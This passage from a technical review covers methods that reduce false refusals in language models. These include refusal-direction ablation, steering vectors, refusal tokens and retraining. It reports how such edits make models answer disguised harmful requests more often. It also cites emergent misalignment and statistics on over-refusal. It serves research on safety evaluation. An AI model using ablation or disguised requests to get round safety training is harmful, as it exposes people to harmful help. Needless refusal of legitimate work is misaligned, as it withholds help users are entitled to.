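with $\alpha$ between 2 and 20 for Qwen3-8B. Ordinary ablation corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 8$, the strength at which refusals disappeared, the edit reverses the component along $\mathbf{v}$ and makes it seven times as large. Editing the safety direction over the same range of strengths produced no wrong events, so strength alone is unlikely to explain the errors. Still, a weaker edit might have preserved more of the facts.

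Even an edit that leaves the model's knowledge intact may not make it truthful, because refusing is only one of the behaviours it learned. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about censored subjects, though they sometimes give the correct facts. The paper tests several ways to make the models more truthful, including steering and further training, but none eliminated the false answers.

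### A separate direction for each category of refusal

An editor can also divide refusals by reason instead of subject. *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering* (2025) introduced SafeSteer, which uses a separate vector for each category of risk to steer the model towards safe answers without forcing it to refuse. *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (Alagharu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to false refusals.

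They used a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to begin each response with a marker. One marker introduces an answer, and five others introduce refusals of different kinds:

- incomplete requests, such as a question based on a false assumption
- questions with no definite answer, such as which instrument sounds most soulful
- requests beyond the model's abilities, such as making a video
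- requests for the model's own feelings or experiences
- requests that raise safety concerns

For each category, Alagharu and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector between its requests and harmless ones. They kept only the 200 largest of the vector's 4,096 coordinates, in the hope of affecting other behaviour less. (García-Ferrero and colleagues' vector was spread over far more coordinates, so this step could discard much of a refusal direction.)

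A small classifier predicts from the model's activation whether the model should refuse a request. The method then picks the refusal category whose marker the model gives the highest probability. It adds that category's vector if the model should refuse and subtracts it if the model should answer. On validation data, the classifier flagged 96.9% of the requests that the model should refuse and 2.1% of those it should answer.

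Alagharu and colleagues report that the average false refusal rate over five sets of harmless requests fell from 17.08% to 3.38%, a drop of 13.70 percentage points, or about 80% in relative terms. The average refusal rate over nine sets of harmful requests rose from 65.21% to 79.38%, an increase of 14.17 percentage points, or about 22%. On XSTest's harmless questions, refusals fell from 28.0% to 3.6%.

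The researchers also trained one vector that combines the five categories. It reduced false refusals less, to 8.15%, and raised refusals of harmful requests almost as much, to 78.07%. Choosing a vector for each request may help with false refusals, but the researchers also made the vectors differently in the two methods. The combined vector was much less effective in the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, where it lowered the average false refusal rate only from 29.39% to 27.94% and raised the rate on XSTest from 8.4% to 11.2%.

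The average capability score was 55.24 before the edit and 55.22 after it, and the MMLU score stayed at 59.07. These results are probably too favorable, because the category vectors and the combined vector produced identical scores on all six capability measures, to two decimal places. Two different edits would normally lead to different answers on at least a few of the thousands of questions.

This is probably because the steering had little or no effect during these tests. The category method steers newly generated tokens, but tests of this kind usually compare the probabilities of fixed answers without generating any text. If so, the scores are weak evidence of how the edit affects knowledge or reasoning. A test such as GSM8K, in which the model writes out its solution, would be more informative.

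Alagharu and colleagues also didn't test whether an edit can remove one category of refusal and keep the others, because their method chooses a category for each request and can steer towards or away from any category. Joad and colleagues found that different refusal directions have much the same effect on refusal rates, which suggests that removing only one category may be difficult. A direct test would be to subtract only one category's vector, such as the one for requests about feelings, and then measure refusals in all five categories.

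## Retraining on borderline requests instead of editing

Unlike editing, retraining doesn't require developers to find the direction or feature behind false refusals. They collect pseudo-harmful requests, pair each one with a good answer, and use gradient descent to make those answers more likely. Because gradient descent determines where the weights change, developers can limit side effects only through the training examples and settings.

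### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

In full fine-tuning, training can change every weight in the model. A low-rank adapter, often called LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to some of the matrices:

$$\mathbf{W}' = \mathbf{W} + \mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}.$$

If $\mathbf{W}$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 16, then $\mathbf{B}$ has 16 columns and $\mathbf{A}$ has 16 rows. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $\mathbf{W}$.

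Ablation written into the weights has the same form, with $\mathbf{B} = -\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{A} = \mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{W}$. A rank-one adapter could therefore learn exactly the edit that Wang, Hu and colleagues compute from average activations.

A low-rank change can still have broad effects. Ablating the general refusal direction changes each matrix by only rank one, yet it removes true refusals along with false ones. The rank limits how many directions the change to each matrix can use, but not how large the change is or which requests it affects. Full fine-tuning doesn't have even this limit, so developers rely on a low learning rate and a short training run to limit the change.

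With either method, the other examples in the training data are the main protection against unwanted changes to the model. If they include ordinary conversations, mathematics and refusals of harmful requests, a change that makes the model worse at any of these raises the training error, so gradient descent works against it.

### FalseReject: 16,000 requests with answers

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, built a large training set of this kind. One language model wrote requests that looked dangerous but weren't, and a second model judged whether each was unsafe. The first model then used these judgements to write more convincing ones. The researchers kept a request only if at least one of four other models refused it and a final check found it harmless. This produced about 15,000 training requests in 44 categories and 1,100 test requests. People also checked the test requests.

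Each answer describes a harmless and a potentially harmful reading of the request, responds in full to the harmless one, and adds a caution about the other.

The researchers trained five base models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and no earlier safety training. They trained each on 12,000 general examples and 1,300 from FalseReject, and compared it with a model trained on general examples alone. In one version the general examples were ordinary instructions, and in the other they contained long written reasoning. The table gives the scores without and with the FalseReject examples. For the harmless requests, the score is the share the model answered fully or partly. For AdvBench's harmful requests, it is the share the model refused or answered only in a safe, partial way.

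| Model and general data | Hard OR-Bench (harmless) | FalseReject test (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instructions | 44.6 → 64.7 | 57.4 → 98.8 | 100 → 100 | 52.2 → 54.0 | 51.3 → 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | 53.3 → 77.5 | 65.5 → 99.2 | 100 → 100 | 68.5 → 68.6 | 68.6 → 72.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 98.3 → 100 | 97.3 → 100 | 17.1 → 100 | 66.6 → 66.7 | 81.4 → 82.5 |
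| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 97.8 → 99.9 | 96.7 → 100 | 32.3 → 100 | 76.1 → 75.1 | 91.9 → 90.9 |

With ordinary instructions, the FalseReject examples clearly reduced false refusals. The gain on FalseReject's own test was about twice as large in Llama as the gain on OR-Bench, probably because the test requests came from the same process as the training requests. OR-Bench is the better guide to what a developer could expect on new requests. (Even that test isn't fully independent, because the researchers used OR-Bench as one source of material for their requests.)

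The scoring also favours the method. A cautious partial answer counts as a success on both harmless and harmful requests, so a model that gave one to every request would score 100% on all three refusal tests. The method trains models to give this kind of answer. When Kim and Kim scored their own models, they counted partial refusals and overly cautious answers as failures on harmless requests, so the two studies' rates can't be compared.

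Across all five models and both kinds of general data, MMLU scores changed by between −2.2 and +2.0 points, with an average change close to zero. GSM8K scores changed by between −1.9 and +4.0 points. The examples evidently did not lower scores consistently, but a developer who retrains a single model could still see its scores drop by a point or two.

These experiments show how to avoid false refusals when training a new chat model. Edits are for finished chat models that already make false refusals, and the experiments don't show what happens when a developer retrains one of those.

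### Refusal tokens: training a dial into the model

Retraining normally sets a single refusal rate, so a developer who wants a different rate has to train again. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, avoid this by starting every response in the training data with a marker, one for answers and another for refusals. In a second version, which Alagharu and colleagues later steered, each of five categories of refusal has its own marker.

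After training, the model gives the refusal marker a probability $p$ before it writes anything else. The operator chooses a threshold $T$, and the software inserts the marker only if $p > T$. Suppose a harmless request has $p = 0.6$ and a harmful one has $p = 0.99$. With a threshold of 0.5 the model refuses both requests, and with a threshold of 0.8 it refuses only the harmful one. If the model gives both requests the same probability, no threshold can separate them.

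Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on general conversations and about 10,000 refusals, then tested it on 379 requests that resembled the refused ones but deserved an answer. They also trained some versions on about 1,000 borderline requests with proper answers.

| Training data besides conversations | False refusals | Average capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 31.8% | 61.5 |
| Refusals, one refusal marker | 32.9% | 61.0 |
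| Refusals and borderline answers | 18.2% | 61.6 |
| Refusals and borderline answers, one refusal marker | 13.3% | 62.0 |
| Refusals and borderline answers, five refusal markers | 11.6% | 62.0 |

The borderline answers accounted for most of the improvement, although there was only one for every ten refusals. The marker helped further only when the training data included borderline answers.

Separate markers let the operator adjust one kind of refusal at a time. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 for two categories raised their refusal rates from about 85% to 90% in one and 94% in the other, while false refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. With a single marker, the same threshold raised false refusals to 22.8%. Jain and colleagues chose these thresholds using the test requests, so the results on new requests would probably be slightly worse.

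Of 323 responses that began with the answer marker, the judging model still labelled 46 (14%) as refusals. An operator who raises the threshold to remove false refusals will therefore not remove all of them.

### Safe completions: rewarding the answer

FalseReject and refusal tokens both rely on examples of good responses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method OpenAI used for GPT-5 that changes the reward instead. Earlier safety training taught models to decide whether a request was harmful, then either answer it in full or refuse. This works badly for requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, because a fireworks technician and someone planning an attack can ask the same question.

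In safe-completion training, the model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without the dangerous details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each response the reward

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ is how helpful the response is and $s$ is how well it complies with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a fully detailed answer to a risky request has $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.1$, a bare refusal has $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, and general guidance has $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$. The rewards are 0.09, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the guidance. For a harmless request, a full answer would have a safety score of 1 and earn the highest reward, while a false refusal would earn almost nothing.

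OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. Outside reviewers rated their responses to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful on 53% of the prompts and the other model on 30%.

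Helpfulness, as scored by an automated judge, rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. It rose only slightly on benign prompts, which is weak evidence that false refusals fell, since removing many of them should have raised that score considerably. The averages also covered only responses the judge rated safe, so the two models' scores come from somewhat different sets of prompts. Yuan and colleagues include no false-refusal rate in their main results.

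An outside developer can't easily copy the method because it needs a detailed safety policy and reward models for both scores. Kwon and colleagues try to get similar responses by steering the model, but they keep its existing boundary between answering and refusing.

### R1 1776: retraining away political refusals

In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions about Chinese politics. García-Ferrero and colleagues' edit to the Qwen models had the same purpose.

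According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and built a multilingual classifier to detect questions about them. This gave it 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censored responses. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release* adds that the users had consented and that Perplexity trained the model with Nvidia's NeMo software.

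If a model has learned false statements about an event, an edit that removes its tendency to refuse may only expose them, whereas retraining on correct answers can replace them. The result of retraining depends on the quality of those answers. Perplexity reports that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was among its biggest challenges, but according to The Decoder, it hasn't disclosed its exact sources.

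*R1 1776*, Perplexity's own page for the finished model, describes it as unbiased and accurate, with its reasoning ability preserved. Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, using human annotators and judging models to estimate how often it evaded a question or gave a sanitised response. An independent test would also have to check factual accuracy, include subjects outside the 300 that Perplexity chose, and measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

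### How far narrow training spreads

Training on one kind of request can change responses to others. Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse questions about events after its training data ended. Adding 2,000 such refusals raised its refusal rate from about 0% to 15% on ordinary trivia questions, and from about 40% to 50% on other kinds of questionable request. Even 200 refusals had some effect. When they added one answerable question about dated events for every refusal, the refusal rates on other subjects no longer increased.

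An experiment by Kim and Kim shows a similar spread, though they don't emphasise it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful requests with reasoned refusals, and added a stock apology only for the roughly 51 requests that contained a chosen word. When the word was "kill", compliance fell from 82% to 76% on harmless requests about killing, and from 60% to 42% on harmless requests about money, even though the apologies weren't tied to "money". Each word had only 50 test requests, but compliance on the money requests also fell to 42% when the apology was tied to "drug", "steal" or "shoot".

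The spread can also be useful. In the FalseReject experiments with reasoning data, Llama 3 8B's score on AdvBench's harmful requests rose from 17.1% to 100%, even though all 1,300 added requests were harmless. The model had apparently learned a cautious way of responding that carried over to harmful requests.

The best-known harmful case is emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then answered a selected set of unrelated questions maliciously about 20% of the time. The effect disappeared when the training requests asked for insecure code for a class, so the implied intent mattered as well as the code. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) linked the effect to internal features for hostile characters,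 and reported that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it.

Helpful answers to harmless questions imply no bad intent, so they seem unlikely to cause the same problem. The greater risk is mislabelled data. If some of the "harmless" requests are harmful, training teaches the model to answer them, and it could start answering similar requests too.

### Editing and retraining compared

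Edits need far less data than retraining. Wang, Hu and colleagues computed their vectors from 128 requests of each of three kinds, and used sets of 32 to choose the best candidates. They needed no written answers because their method uses only the activations for the requests. Kim and Kim trained on 1,280 requests with responses, Zhang, Xu and colleagues on 13,300, and Perplexity collected 40,000 prompts. Retraining also requires someone to write or generate good answers, and the model learns any errors in them.

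Retraining also takes more computation than editing. The FalseReject runs made three passes through the data in batches of eight, about 5,000 weight updates, on a server with eight A100 processors. Kim and Kim used QLoRA, which needs much less memory because it trains an adapter and stores the original weights in compressed form. Once training is done, a fully fine-tuned model runs as fast as the original, as does a model with an ablation written into its weights.

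If the developer keeps an adapter separate from the model, removing it restores the original. Undoing full fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the old weights. The strength of the change is easier to adjust with an edit, where the developer chooses a new $\lambda$, or with refusal tokens, where the operator changes a threshold.

The two approaches have similar measured losses in general capability. Ablation changed MMLU and ARC-C scores by about a point at most. Retraining is less predictable. Leaving out the stock apology lowered the MMLU score of Kim and Kim's Llama model by almost six points but raised Mistral 7B's by 4.3 points. These opposite changes suggest that small differences in training can move a score by several points, regardless of their effect on refusals.

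Direct comparisons of retraining and editing are rare and imperfect. In an appendix, Wang, Hu and colleagues compare ablation with DRO, which they describe as training-based. After ablation, Llama 2 7B answered 85.2% of the harmless XSTest questions and 0% of the harmful ones. With DRO, it answered 58.5% and 1.5%. However, DRO trains a safety prompt that accompanies each request and doesn't change the model's weights, so this comparison doesn't test fine-tuning. The researchers also took the DRO figures from Cao and colleagues instead of running DRO themselves.

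Kim and Kim come closer to comparing retraining with editing. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on different kinds of refusal and also applied the steering method SCANS. The table gives compliance rates, including those on MaliciousInstruct, a second set of harmful requests.

| Refusals in the training data | SCANS | Harmless XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and reason | No | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
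| Apology and reason | Yes | 52% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Reason alone | No | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason alone | Yes | 74% | 68% | 1% | 5% |
| Reason specific to the request | No | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |
| Reason specific to the request | Yes | 84% | 81% | 5% | 5% |

Better training data reduced false refusals more than SCANS did, and combining the two reduced them most. The model trained with request-specific reasons answered slightly more harmful requests than the original, while SCANS alone didn't change how many were answered. Kim and Kim didn't report capability scores for the steered models, so the comparison leaves out lost capability, the main weakness of SCANS. They also trained each version from the base model, which someone with only the finished chat model can't do.

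Retrained models may resist adversarial prompts better than ablated ones. Goyal and Daumé found that ablation weakened this resistance, while models trained with FalseReject resisted several automated attacks as well as the comparison models or slightly better. For example, one attack succeeded on 45.5% of 200 harmful requests against Qwen2.5 7B trained with FalseReject, compared with 51.5% against the comparison model. But the ablated models were finished chat models and the retrained ones started from base models, so the difference may not come from the method.

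None of these studies compares the two methods on the same released chat model by fine-tuning one copy on pseudo-harmful requests, ablating a false-refusal vector from another, and giving both the same tests. That experiment would be inexpensive for a model with 8 billion parameters. It should compare capability and safety at equal false-refusal rates, because either method can look less harmful by changing the model less.

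## What the usual tests of side effects miss

Studies of edits usually check whether the model keeps its general capability, and some also check whether it still refuses plainly harmful requests. An edit can pass both checks and still make the model less safe, because people who want harmful help often disguise their requests. In February 2026, Goyal and Daumé also used disguised requests to test edits meant to reduce false refusals, and found large losses of safety.

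### A check with disguised requests

Goyal and Daumé measured three kinds of side effect:

- changes in unrelated abilities, using MMLU, GSM8K and the perplexity of answers to ordinary requests
- changes in safety on plainly harmful requests
- changes in safety on harmful requests that someone has disguised to get past safety training

They tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Four add a vector to the activations: a difference-in-means vector, the weights of a simple classifier, a vector trained to make good answers more likely, and ReFT-r1, which combines the classifier with the training. The fifth is Wang, Hu and colleagues' orthogonalised ablation. Each method used 256 training examples. For the four that add a vector, these included harmful requests paired with refusals, so every method had some protection for true refusals.

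Each test had 500 questions, except the test of disguised requests, which had 2,500 because it put each of 100 harmful requests in 25 disguises. The safety score is one minus the harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, so it is roughly the share of safe answers.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the five methods raised compliance with PHTest's pseudo-harmful requests by 4 to 10 percentage points from a baseline of 84%. Safety on plainly harmful requests started at 97% and mostly held, changing by −10 to +1 points. Safety on disguised requests started at 55% and fell by 19 to 30 points.

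The table gives the results for orthogonalised ablation in each model, before and after the edit.

| Measure (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHTest requests answered | 84 → 93 | 84 → 91 | 68 → 96 | 63 → 72 |
| Hard OR-Bench requests answered | 43 → 100 | 52 → 87 | 64 → 92 | 35 → 55 |
| MMLU | 55 → 54 | 62 → 60 | 49 → 51 | 29 → 29 |
| GSM8K | 45 → 47 | 19 → 17 | 31 → 35 | 0 → 0 |
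| Safety, plain harmful requests | 97 → 94 | 88 → 93 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 96 |
| Safety, disguised harmful requests | 55 → 30 | 60 → 48 | 92 → 83 | 60 → 50 |

The edit would look nearly harmless without the last row. Llama 3.2 3B lost the fewest points on disguised requests, but its share of unsafe answers still roughly doubled, from 8% to 17%.

Models became less safe on disguised harmful requests in all 20 combinations of method and model. Leaving the harmful requests out of the training examples made little difference, so the protection from training on them did not extend to disguised requests.

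Removing false refusals also doesn't fully explain the loss of safety. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector trained to make good answers more likely lowered compliance on the hard subset of OR-Bench by 21 points, yet it also lowered safety on disguised requests by 19 points. Orthogonalised ablation lowered safety about as much as ReFT-r1 did (25 points against 23), but it raised OR-Bench compliance by 57 points, compared with 5 for ReFT-r1.

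Goyal and Daumé's ablation was narrower than the original. They describe intervening at one chosen layer and token position, while Wang and colleagues ablate at every layer and token. The original edit might therefore reduce safety by more or by less than the table shows.

### Why disguised requests are affected most

Goyal and Daumé attribute the loss to where disguised requests lie in activation space. In a plot of activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B, disguising harmful requests moved them much closer to harmless ones. An edit that makes the model more likely to comply in that region therefore does so for both harmless and disguised harmful requests.

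Tests that use only plainly harmful requests can miss the damage from an edit because those requests are far above the threshold for refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation extends more than 5 along some direction. A plainly harmful request is at 10, while a pseudo-harmful request and a disguised harmful one are both at 6. Adding a vector that moves every activation back by 2 puts the plainly harmful request at 8, where the model still refuses it, and the other two at 4, where the model answers both. The edit fixes the false refusal, but it also makes the model answer the disguised harmful request.

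Orthogonalised ablation needs a slightly different explanation because it leaves the true-refusal direction unchanged. Suppose the model adds an activation's components along the true-refusal direction and the direction specific to false refusals, and refuses if the total exceeds 8.

| Request | Components | Total before ablation | Total after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | (10, 0) | 10 | 10 |
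| Pseudo-harmful | (6, 8) | 14 | 6 |
| Disguised harmful | (5, 5) | 10 | 5 |

Here the model refused the disguised request only because of the component that the edit removes. If real models work this way, some of the caution that causes false refusals also makes them refuse harmful requests that the true-refusal direction would miss.

The evidence for either version is indirect. The plot shows only two of thousands of dimensions, so disguised and harmless requests that appear close together in it may be far apart along the direction being edited. A better test would measure each disguised request's position along that direction before the edit, then check whether the requests nearest the threshold are the ones the model begins to answer.

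The same pattern appeared when Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely more on a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in training. In Llama 3.1 8B, orthogonalised ablation raised the share of answers that followed the text from 35% to 55%. Accuracy without a text fell only from 49% to 46%. But when the text was related to the question but irrelevant to the answer, accuracy fell from 46% to 24%. Edits may therefore tend to do the most damage on inputs that resemble their intended targets.

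One remedy would be to include disguised requests when building or tuning the vector, but Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not protect against new disguises.

### Optimising a vector for two aims

*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method for removing side effects from a steering vector. It addresses a related problem, in which vectors meant for other behaviours make a model answer harmful requests more often. For example, a vector that made Qwen2.5 7B more willing to accept correction from its operators raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 28.7% to 45.0%.

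OPIUM starts from the original vector $\mathbf{v}_A$ and adjusts it by gradient descent. Let $\mathbf{z}_{\mathbf{v}}(x)$ be the activation that a request $x$ produces at a later layer when the vector $\mathbf{v}$ has been added at an earlier one. The method looks for the $\mathbf{v}$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{v}) = \lVert \mathbf{z}_{\mathbf{v}}(x_A) - \mathbf{z}_{\mathbf{v}_A}(x_A)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \mathbf{z}_{\mathbf{v}}(x_B) - \mathbf{z}_{\mathbf{0}}(x_B)\rVert^2,$$

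averaged over two sets of requests. On requests $x_A$, where the original vector does what the editor wants, the model should behave as it does with that vector. On requests $x_B$, where the vector does harm, the model should behave as if unedited. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. After each step the method rescales $\mathbf{v}$ to its original length, so that it can't reduce the harm simply by shrinking the vector.

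OPIUM removed most of the damage caused by the vector that made Qwen2.5 more willing to accept correction. It reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered to between 26.6% and 34.1%, depending on which later layer was used for the comparison. Aravindan and colleagues have no general rule for choosing that layer.

They also applied the method to false refusals, starting from a vector that makes the model refuse more. In this test, $x_A$ are harmful requests and $x_B$ are harmless requests from FalseReject.

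| Model | Edit | Harmless requests answered in full | Harmless requests answered fully or partly | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 56.3% | 95.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Refusal vector | 38.4% | 88.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | OPIUM | 61.3% | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 43.7% | 56.6% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal vector | 39.0% | 51.9% | 15.3% |
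| Llama 3.1 8B | OPIUM | 41.0% | 54.1% | 20.3% |

In Qwen2.5, OPIUM undid all of the fall in full answers and kept about a quarter of the safety gain. Compared with the unedited model, the model with OPIUM fully answered 5 percentage points more of the harmless requests and answered 5 points fewer of the harmful ones. Each test had about 320 requests, so either difference could be due to chance.

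The result for Llama is weaker. OPIUM recovered a little under half of the full answers lost to the refusal vector, but gave up exactly half of the safety gain. The original refusal vector at half strength might have done about as well, if its effects are roughly proportional to its strength. Aravindan and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

OPIUM doesn't yet address Goyal and Daumé's finding. Its tests used only undisguised harmful requests, and its test of false refusals started from a vector that makes the model refuse more, rather than an edit that removes false refusals. Its results also include no scores for knowledge or arithmetic. An editor could add disguised harmful requests to the second set, but OPIUM would still add the same vector to every request. If disguised and pseudo-harmful requests have very similar activations, there may be no fixed vector that can separate them.

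### What "no significant loss" means

Goyal and Daumé report no significant change in MMLU, GSM8K or perplexity for any method except one vector in Qwen2.5. Yet two of the methods lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 7 and 8 points. Whether we can dismiss such drops depends on how precise the test was and how the researchers tested for significance.

A score $p$ measured on $n$ questions has a margin of error of about

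$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a score of 0.55 on 500 questions, the margin of error is 4.4 points either way. The margin for a difference between two such scores is larger, about 6.2 points, because both are uncertain. Drops of 7 and 8 points exceed it. A standard test that treats the two scores as independent samples gives $z$ values of about 2.2 and 2.5, both above the 1.96 threshold for significance at the usual 5% level.

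Goyal and Daumé say they used the 5% level and averaged over three runs, but they don't name the test. They may have compared runs instead of questions, which would raise the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.8, given three runs before the edit and three after. They may also have corrected for making many comparisons. That would be reasonable, since 20 comparisons at the 5% level produce about one false alarm on average. Three of the four vectors built without harmful examples also lowered Llama's MMLU score, by 4 to 6 points, so a real loss of a few points is quite plausible.

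The results for orthogonalised ablation are better. It changed MMLU scores in the four models by −1, −2, +2 and 0 points, an average of −0.25 with a margin of error of about 3. This rules out an average loss of much more than 3 points, but not a loss of 2.

A finding of "no significant loss" is informative only if the test had enough power, meaning a high enough chance of detecting a real loss. With 500 questions and a starting score of 0.55, the standard test would detect a true loss of 8 points about 72% of the time, 5 points about 35%, and 2 points about 10%. Detecting a 1-point loss 80% of the time would take nearly 39,000 questions.

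Editors can get much more from the same questions by comparing the answers one by one. If $b$ questions change from right to wrong after the edit and $c$ change from wrong to right, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}.$$

If the edit changes 25 of the 500 results, 20 for the worse and 5 for the better, the score falls by 3 points. That is well within the 6.2-point margin, but $z$ is 3, which is clear evidence of a loss. The loss is detectable because the questions whose results stay the same no longer add noise.

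An editor who claims that an edit is harmless should also decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, then show that the margin of error excludes anything larger. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* comes closer to this standard than most papers. It reports the smallest effect its tests could usually detect, about 0.1 on a four-point scale, and corrects for the thousands of comparisons it makes. Across its three models, 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviours tested showed significant side effects, which were typically 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed scores by less than 0.01 points.

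The same study tested the common shortcut of treating a vector as safe if it has a low cosine similarity with the refusal direction. The similarity didn't predict how much the vector changed refusals.

A precise measurement doesn't help if the test can't detect the loss. Gemma 2 2B scored 0% on GSM8K before any edit, mainly because it didn't follow the required answer format, so its score couldn't fall. Qwen2.5 7B scored 19% in Goyal and Daumé's test, while Kwon and colleagues measured 82.9%, so format or prompting probably affected the 19% score too. A test can also miss a loss because it covers the wrong subject, as with the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's nine-point loss in engineering.

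The tests of refusals have weaknesses too. JailbreakBench contains only 100 harmful requests, so the test of plain requests can't have included 500 different ones. If it had 100, the 94% safety measured for Llama 3.1 8B would be consistent with a true rate of about 87% to 97%. The 2,500 disguised requests share 25 disguises, so they are less informative than 2,500 independent requests. Different disguises could give a larger or smaller loss, although a fall in every combination is unlikely to be chance.

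### How matching phrases miscounts refusals

Goyal and Daumé measured compliance with pseudo-harmful requests by checking answers for stock refusal phrases such as "I am sorry". The method remains common. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) used a model to identify harmful answers but counted false refusals with a list of phrases.

Phrase matching misses some refusals and wrongly flags some real answers. If $p$ is the true refusal rate, $s$ the share of refusals that the phrases catch, and $f$ the share of real answers that they wrongly flag, the measured rate is

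$$m = s\,p + f\,(1 - p).$$

These errors would matter less if an edit left them unchanged, but an edit can change how a model words its refusals. Suppose a model refuses half of the harmless requests, and the phrases used to detect refusals catch 80% of them and wrongly flag 2% of the real answers. The measured refusal rate is 41%. Now suppose an edit makes the model apologise less, so that the phrases catch only 50% of its refusals. The measured rate falls by 15 percentage points to 26%, even though the model still refuses all the same requests.

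These edits could realistically remove the phrases that open a refusal without removing the refusal itself, because those opening words are an important part of the behaviour the edits target. Goyal and Daumé also used compliance rates to choose the strength and position of their edits, which could favour edits that do this. Orthogonalised ablation's perfect score on the hard subset of OR-Bench in Llama 3.1 8B is therefore worth checking by hand. The model probably does answer many more of these requests, but some of the answers may be evasive.

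Even with a judging model, the result depends on what counts as an answer. Aravindan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort answers to harmless requests into refusals, partial answers and full answers. The unedited Qwen2.5 answered 56% of the requests if only full answers count, and 95% if partial answers count too. Compared with the unedited model, OPIUM raised compliance by 5 points if only full answers count, but lowered it by 1 point if partial answers are included.

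Counting harmful answers can also mislead, because a broken model can look safe. In Qwen2.5, the vector trained to make good answers more likely reduced safety on disguised requests by only 5 points, the least of any method, and raised safety on plain requests by 5 points. But it also lowered the MMLU score from 62% to 33% and raised perplexity from 3.8 to 16. The model had probably lost some of its ability to write a coherent harmful answer.

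An editor can correct for counting errors by reading a random sample of answers from both versions of the model. The sample gives separate estimates of $s$ and $f$ for each version, and the true rate is then

$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}.$$

In the example, this gives $(0.41 - 0.02)/(0.80 - 0.02) = 0.5$ before the edit and $(0.26 - 0.02)/(0.50 - 0.02) = 0.5$ after it, so the improvement disappears.

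### What few studies measure

Even a precise multiple-choice test covers little of what people use language models for. It leaves out long answers, where small errors can build up over hundreds of tokens. Bas and Novak (2025), in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, scored written answers after steering models towards traits and roles. Coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 when the researchers asked for the same traits in the prompt, and relevance to the topic was 44.0, compared with about 80. Their edits were meant to change the style and content of every answer, so an edit against false refusals should do less damage. The results still show that steering can seriously harm written answers in ways that a test of single-letter answers might not detect.

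There is also little evidence on agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as search engines or calculators. Studies that deliberately steer tool use show how easily it can change. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), adding a vector strongly reduced tool use in five models, while removing that direction increased it. The extra tool use mostly lowered accuracy or quality. The effect may also vary irregularly with the strength of the edit. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes an edit intended to make a model use tools more readily. At a medium strength, the share of tasks in which the model used no tools rose from 38% to 58%. At a higher strength, the model made more than four tool calls per task.

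Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) found in *MetaSteer* that steering that affected written text more strongly also tended to have a stronger effect in agent settings such as bargaining games. None of these studies edited refusals, so it is still unknown whether removing false refusals makes an agent act more rashly.

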